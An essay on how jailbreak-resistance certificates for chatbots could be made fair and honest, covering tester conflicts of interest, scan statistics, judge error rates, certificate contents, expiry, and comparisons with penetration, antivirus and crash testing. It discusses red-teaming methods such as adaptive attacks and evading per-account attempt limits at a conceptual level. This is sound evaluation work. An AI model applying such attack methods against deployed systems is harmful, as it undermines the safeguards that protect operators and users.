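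SecureIQLab describes its AI firewall test as "non-commissioned" and independently funded. Under its plan, vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy, so the laboratory presumably earns more when many products do well. This is a reason to look at how hard the test is, though it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the scores.

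Vendors see preliminary results before publication, have two weeks to dispute them, and can ask to withdraw any time before the dispute phase ends. The plan allows withdrawal on only three grounds: the product is out of scope, it isn't generally available, or publication would not serve the public interest. The last ground leaves a lot to SecureIQLab's judgement. If a vendor withdraws after the test, the laboratory lists the product as "Tested, not published".

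The plan follows a testing standard from AMTSO, which requires a laboratory to give public notice of a test, treat the products equally and disclose who funded it. Compliance is evidence that the test was conducted fairly, but not that the attacks were any good. SecureIQLab alone is responsible for the plan's content.

SecureIQLab also works directly for vendors. F5, whose AI security product is on the list for the non-commissioned test, hired the laboratory to assess AI Guardrails with 19,679 adversarial test cases. F5 presents the result as the third-party validation that customers need "to deploy AI with confidence". In its test plan, however, SecureIQLab disclaims any warranty that its report will be accurate or complete, and makes readers solely responsible for assessing it before they act. Such disclaimers are routine, but a customer who relies on F5's claim will bear the loss if it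 is wrong.

Gray Swan (2026) keeps its private testing for AI developers more separate from its public tracker. It pays for the tracker itself, keeps editorial control of it and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which also makes models. iAfrica reports that an NVIDIA model had the tracker's worst prompt-injection result, which is only mildly reassuring because the injection benchmark isn't one of those 12. The result therefore can't show whether NVIDIA's involvement affected the 12.

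### Who owns the scanner

Several of the best-known scanners belong to companies that sell AI models or services. NVIDIA owns garak and Microsoft owns PyRIT. In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly bought promptfoo, a popular scanner that is often used to test OpenAI's models.

A scanner's owner can gain an advantage without falsifying anything, because it decides which probes to write next and which detectors to trust. Its engineers may also see a new probe weeks before a rival does, in time to train a model against it. The advantage can be unintentional, since people naturally write tests for the weaknesses they already know about, and those tend to be the ones their own company has been fixing.

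Open code protects well against the cruder kinds of bias because outsiders can check it, as Erez and colleagues did with garak's detectors. Promptfoo users can also replace the default judge, an OpenAI model, with another company's model. A vendor who wants outsiders to believe a good result could also run a competitor's scanner, which would cost little and remove the most obvious suspicion of bias.

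SecureIQLab (2026) describes SOCx, its own closed testing platform, in which AI agents write and run attacks as they go and learn from each engagement. The laboratory's head of engineering argues that fixed scripts would be out of date before the results came out, and the evidence on adaptive attacks supports him. But if the agents improve between the first product and the last, the last one faces a harder test. In its plan for the AI firewall test, the laboratory promises to isolate each vendor's environment to prevent "shared learning effects", which should help. Outsiders can't confirm that it does, because only the laboratory has the platform and nobody else can rerun the test.

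## What a fair certificate would have to state

A certificate is unfair to the buyers who rely on it if it overstates the test results, and to vendors if two systems that are equally hard to attack get different verdicts. AMTSO describes its standard for antivirus tests in similar terms, as fairness for vendors and transparency for their customers.

Two systems are equally hard to attack if the same attackers, with the same goals and the same number of attempts, would succeed equally often on both. Two chatbots may therefore be equally hard to attack for people who paste jailbreaks from the web, but not for specialists. Because scan results vary randomly, a certifier can't promise equally resistant systems the same verdict, but it can give them the same chance of passing.

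### Two hard cases

A chatbot that answers almost every message with "I can't help with that" could truthfully be certified as resistant, because jailbreaks get nothing out of it. It would get the same verdict as a useful chatbot with the same attack success rate. The definition seems to allow this, but a buyer would assume that the certified chatbot was a working product, even though nobody had shown that it was. A vendor whose useful chatbot narrowly failed could also complain that it would have passed by refusing more.

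A certifier can fix this by also sending harmless requests and reporting the share refused. Antivirus testers have the same problem with products that block too much. AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) points out that a product with many false alarms may be no better than one that catches less malware. According to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, the laboratory visits about 1,000 popular domains and installs about 100 ordinary programs to see what each product wrongly blocks. The certifier needn't decide how many refusals are too many, since a bank may accept more than a bookshop.

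In the other hard case, no attack succeeds on either of two models, but they refuse in different styles. Model A refuses in one sentence, and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. Model B explains at length why the request is dangerous, and the judge wrongly flags one in 500. If a model passes only when the judge flags none of 2,995 responses, A passes 74% of the time and B about 0.25% of the time. Having people read every flagged response removes this difference.

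Reading the flagged attempts doesn't help if the judge misses more successes on one model than on the other. Suppose instead that attacks can succeed on both models, and the judge catches 90% of the successes on A and 50% on B. To rule out a true success rate of 0.1% on each, the tester needs about 3,300 attempts with no detected success on A and about 6,000 on B. Treating the two vendors fairly therefore requires more attempts on B.

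Such differences between models are plausible. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which measured success rates fell as the target's responses got longer, perhaps because the judge's error rate changed with length. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own output when judging, which is a good reason not to let a vendor's model judge that vendor's product.

### The contents

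The certificate should include all the items below because omitting any of them could mislead readers about what the tests showed, or make the verdict depend on luck or style.

1. The target and its version, including the system prompt, filters, tools, permissions and sampling settings. AMTSO's *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018) asks antivirus testers to cover all of a product's relevant capabilities for a similar reason. If a filter is an optional extra, the certificate needs separate results with and without it.
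2. The threat model, with an exact rule for what counts as success and a list of what nobody tested. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings in their own right.
3. The number of attempts allowed per goal.
4. The sample size and the upper bound it supports, with the number of distinct prompts, the rule for passing and the results of every scan the vendor ran.
5. The detector's error rates on responses from this target that people have labelled.
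6. The adaptive effort, meaning who tried to break the target, for how long, with what access, and what they found.
7. The share of harmless requests that the target refused.
8. An expiry date and the grounds on which the issuer will withdraw the certificate.

The EU's cybersecurity scheme for computer products, known as EUCC, provides a precedent for stating effort. Its levels of vulnerability analysis indicate "the degree of cybersecurity evaluation activities carried out", according to a regulation on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database. Readers can learn from the level how hard the evaluators tried, which is useful even when they found nothing. Days of work are a crude measure for language models, because one talented person may find in an afternoon what others miss in a month. A certificate could also report how quickly the same testers broke other products.

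A product may also depend on a model that another company runs and can change without notice. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, surveyed 128 researchers and practitioners about audit requirements drawn from the literature. The only requirement they added as a result concerned outside components like these. One respondent said that an auditor who can't see into a component can't defend a strong claim about it. For such a component, the certificate should give the model name and test dates, and state that the vendor can't confirm the exact version.

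Certificates could also state how well each entry is supported. *GenOS* (2026) proposes a certificate for AI systems that write code, in which each safety check is either sound (it never wrongly accepts something), has an upper bound on how often it wrongly accepts something, or is explicitly unsupported. For a chatbot, the check on a spending cap might be sound, the jailbreak rate might have an upper bound, and resistance to attacks in Welsh might be unsupported. Listing Welsh as unsupported is clearer than leaving it out, because readers might not notice the omission.

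### Choosing a rule for passing

A rule that allows no successful attacks can fail good products. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% success rate and a product's true rate is 0.02%, five times better than required. The product has only about a 55% chance of passing a test of 2,995 attempts. If the certifier instead makes 4,742 attempts and allows one success, that chance rises to about 75%. A product whose true rate is 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing under either rule. The longer test costs more, but it is fairer to vendors without being laxer for buyers.

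The vendor has to choose between these tests before seeing any results. If a vendor could run the short test and extend it to the long one after a single successful attack, a product with a true attack success rate of 0.1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The certificate should state when the vendor and the tester agreed on which test to use.

### Expiry and withdrawal

If the vendor replaces the model, none of the measured figures apply to the new one. Different prompts may succeed against the new model. Its answers may also be phrased differently, so the judge's error rates need to be measured again.

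A new system prompt can also affect jailbreak resistance. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tried 15 role prompts from a prompt-sharing community on two Llama 2 models and found preliminary evidence that the choice of prompt affects how well a jailbreak works. Because it tested only two old models and one attack, this is weak evidence about today's products, but a vendor still can't assume that a change of persona is harmless.

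A stricter filter tends to block more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests, and a looser one does the reverse. After changing a filter, the vendor therefore can't keep both the old attack rate and the old refusal rate on the certificate.

A new tool can make a certificate misleading even if the success rate stays the same, because the original attack goals didn't include misusing that tool. SC Media describes an assistant that searches a company's documents and passed its tests six months ago. Since then, the company has added three document collections and two outside services. Nobody has checked whether users can now reach documents they aren't allowed to see.

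Repeating the whole test after every corrected typo would be excessive. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing when a change could materially affect the claim. But a vendor who has to pay for the retest has a reason to call a change immaterial. A compromise is to send a few hundred attack prompts after any change. If 300 fresh prompts of the same kind all fail, that rules out only success rates above about 1%. This would be enough to catch a serious mistake, but not to renew a certificate that claims a rate of 0.1%.

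A certificate can also go out of date while the product stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. A later amendment to the EU scheme, also on EUR-Lex, explains that a change in the threats to an unchanged product may require a reassessment. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, extend it, or withdraw it and perhaps issue a new one with a different scope. For a chatbot, the new certificate might exclude the new attack method.

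EUCC certificates last at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period, according to JD Supra. That seems much too long for language models, since a published attack can spread within days. A few months is easier to defend, but nobody can calculate the right period from a scan, because the results don't show when someone will invent a better attack.

The certificate needs a separate rule for withdrawal, because a single prompt can work often even when the average success rate is low, and buyers would want to know about it. The issuer could promise to suspend the certificate if anyone reports a prompt within its scope that works in at least 10 of 50 new attempts. Hiding a failed scan or an update should also be grounds for withdrawal, as should advertising more than the certificate supports. Under the EU scheme, vendors must keep their marketing within the certificate's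 terms and stop using the certificate once it lapses, according to *EUCC*, a page from the testing company Secura.

### A certificate with numbers

Suppose a travel insurer wants a certificate for a chatbot that answers questions about claims. The chatbot has no tools, and the insurer mainly worries that people will use it to write false claims.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Claims chatbot 4.2, with the model version, system prompt, filter and sampling settings on file |
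| Test dates | 3 to 14 March |
| Attacker | A customer who sends single messages in English, knows published jailbreaks and hasn't seen the system prompt |
| Success | The reply gives usable help with a false insurance claim |
| Attempts allowed | 20 per goal, after which the insurer blocks the account |
| Prompts | 2,995 independent random draws from a program that combines 150 goals with 25 published methods and writes new wording each time; each prompt sent once |
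| Rule for passing | No confirmed successes; agreed on 1 March; no other scans of this version |
| Result | The judge flagged 14 responses, and two readers found that all 14 attacks had failed |
| Detector errors | The judge caught 65 of 100 successful responses that people had labelled |
| Upper bound | 0.22% of attempts, with 95% confidence |
| Adaptive effort | Two experienced testers, 15 days each; they found one working attack, which the insurer fixed before the scan, and none in the five days after the fix |
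| Harmless requests | 24 of 1,000 refused, or between 1.5% and 3.6% with 95% confidence |
| Not tested | Longer conversations, other languages, uploaded documents |
| Expiry | 12 June, or any change to the target |
| Withdrawal | A prompt within scope that works in at least 10 of 50 attempts; an unreported scan or change; advertising beyond the stated claim |

If the judge caught every success, 2,995 independent clean attempts would give a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate per attempt, by the earlier calculation for clean scans. If the judge catches only 65% of successes, the bound rises to 0.1%/0.65, or about 0.15%.

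But the 65% is an estimate from 100 responses, and the judge's true catch rate could be as low as about 55%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, one can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the scan and the catch rate. The scan alone then gives a bound of 0.123%, and dividing that by the low catch rate, 0.548, gives the 0.22% in the table.

The tester also needs 100 successful responses, but the scan produced none. One way to get them is to remove the chatbot's restrictions, send it the same requests and have people label the answers. This assumes that the judge would recognise answers from a real jailbreak just as easily, which may be wrong if those answers contain more warnings or odd formatting. Alternatively, people could read all 2,995 responses. At two minutes each, that would take about 100 hours and bring the bound back to 0.1% if the readers made no mistakes. For a certificate,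 paying people to do this may well be better than a long dispute over the judge.

The certificate could then read, "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.22% of single English messages drawn from the listed goals and methods would have gotten version 4.2, as tested in March, to help with a false claim." If an attacker made 20 attempts at a goal, each with a fresh prompt from the same program, the chance of at least one success, averaged over the goals, would be at most about 4.4%.

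Nothing in the table would justify the words "resistant to jailbreaks" in an advertisement. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.22%, the chance is about 89%. Protection therefore depends heavily on the insurer's limit of 20 attempts, which someone who can open 50 accounts can get around.

### Should anyone issue one?

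Some people would prefer no certificate at all. Readers overlook qualifications, and a manager who sees the word "certified" may never open the table. He may then give the assistant more permissions or stop paying for monitoring, so the certificate could make the company less safe even if every figure in it is correct. SC Media describes a related problem: leaders believe a system has passed validation when nobody has tested its main security boundaries. A bound on published methods is also least useful to people facing skilled attackers, even though they need protection most.

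The main reply is that buyers will look for assurance anyway. Without a certificate, they have the vendor's own claims, which may rest on a single clean scan with settings the vendor chose. A certificate that lists untested attacks at least lets a cautious buyer ask about them. This reply is convincing for a full certificate, but much less so for a badge with no numbers.

A narrow statistical statement, like the insurer's, is attractive because it can be true and others can check it. Buyers who face different attackers can put their own number of attempts into the formula. The statement also needs few assumptions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies instructions for a model that screens out attacks, using a bound that holds for any distribution of inputs, as long as the test inputs are drawn independently from it. If none of the candidate instructions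 meets the limit, the method certifies nothing, and a certifier should be equally willing to refuse a vendor a certificate.

However, according to the same paper, a change in the attack mix, the users or the judge model can invalidate its certificate, and the bound doesn't cover adaptive attackers. The insurer's statement is therefore good evidence about attacks by customers who copy old jailbreaks, but weak evidence about attacks by a fraudster who has a week to adapt. It is useful if the insurer expects most attacks to be copied jailbreaks.

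Others would certify limits on what the system can do. Testers can assume the attacker already controls the model and check whether the surrounding software still blocks forbidden actions. OWASP recommends sending crafted tool calls to the access controls without going through the model, and warns that a rule written only in the system prompt isn't enforced against injection. For document search, it recommends querying the index as different users. If the index returns a document the user isn't allowed to see, the system fails the test, even if the model doesn't use it.

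This turns an open-ended search for prompts into a list that testers can often finish. An assistant with 12 tools and four kinds of user has 48 combinations to check, though each may need several tests with different amounts or file names. The results also remain valid when the model changes, as long as the access controls stay the same, which removes one of the main reasons a certificate would expire.

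Permission limits do little against jailbreaks. The insurer's chatbot has no tools, so it would pass every permission test while helping people write false claims. Limits are still the best thing to certify for an agent that handles money or files.

The remaining proposal is a structured safety argument, in which the vendor states one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The insurer's main claim might be that the chatbot won't noticeably increase its losses from fraud. The supporting claims could be that published jailbreaks rarely work, that skilled testers needed days to find a new one, that the chatbot can't approve payments, and that staff check unusual claims. The scan supports only the claim about published jailbreaks.

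This comes closest to what the insurer wants to know, because an attack on the chatbot costs money only if the false claim also gets past the staff. Owotogbe and colleagues draw a similar distinction between testing, which produces evidence about behaviour, and auditing, which assesses whether that evidence supports a stated claim. In their survey, respondents agreed with 81% of the statements they rated on what an audit should cover. The survey measured opinions, and only about 8% of those invited replied, so it isn't evidence that such audits catch more weaknesses.

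Judgement is also the weak point of this approach. A vendor can write a persuasive argument that rests on one bad assumption, for example that staff will notice a well-written false claim. Two assessors may disagree about whether the evidence is enough, so equivalent systems could get different verdicts. The work is also expensive, and one of the surveyed practitioners warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". A published template and an independent assessor would help, but assessors would still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

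### Penetration tests, antivirus tests and crash tests

Penetration testing is the closest comparison, and all the practices described here would suit a chatbot. A client hires skilled people to attack a computer system within an agreed scope and report what they find. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares this to a health check, which looks for problems early enough to treat them. The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* requires a test before the first release, then at least once a year and after any significant change to the system's architecture. The UK government's *Penetration testing* (2016) also recommends exploratory testing for weaknesses that more advanced attackers could use.

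The comparison fails for repairs. A tester who finds an ordinary software flaw can often point to the faulty code, and the developer can fix it and confirm that the flaw is gone. When someone finds a jailbreak, training the model to refuse that prompt may leave it open to the same request in other words. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr found that penetration testing clients received ambiguous and inconsistent services because of failures at the beginning and end of engagements. They argue that standards may be needed there more than for the testing itself. A certificate that standardizes the scope and the report, but leaves testers free to invent attacks, would follow that advice.

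Antivirus testing offers a better model for comparing products. AV-Comparatives updates the products, then sends the same malicious web address to every test machine at the same time. It monitors each machine for changes instead of relying on the product's own report. To keep small differences due to luck from deciding a ranking, it groups products with similar scores and treats those in a group as equally effective if their false alarms are below the industry average. AV-Comparatives warns in its description of the test that a score of 100% "only demonstrates" protection against the particular samples used.

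But current malware samples represent near-future attacks better than current jailbreak samples do, because the same malicious file may attack thousands of machines, while anyone can reword a prompt for a particular target with almost no effort. Testers can also usually see whether a program has changed the machine, but they often have to argue about whether an answer was harmful. Testers of language models also have to write new attacks, whereas AMTSO's principles forbid malware testers to create new malware, partly because plenty of samples are already in circulation.

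Crash-test ratings show how a certificate could handle versions and expiry. Euro NCAP's *How to read the stars* explains that the European car-testing programme updates its criteria every three years and that a rating lasts up to six years. The rating then expires because the standards have changed, even if the car hasn't. Some cars have one rating with standard equipment and a higher one with an optional safety pack, just as a chatbot might have different results with and without a filter. Another version of the page, Euro NCAP's *How To Read The Stars*, adds that manufacturers must confirm each year that nothing affecting the rating has changed.

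A car's crash rating can last for years because crashes aren't designed to exploit that car's weaknesses. Small changes in a crash also tend to have small effects, so a good result at one speed is decent evidence about slightly lower speeds. But changing a few words in a prompt can turn a language model's refusal into an answer, and an attacker can keep changing them until that happens.
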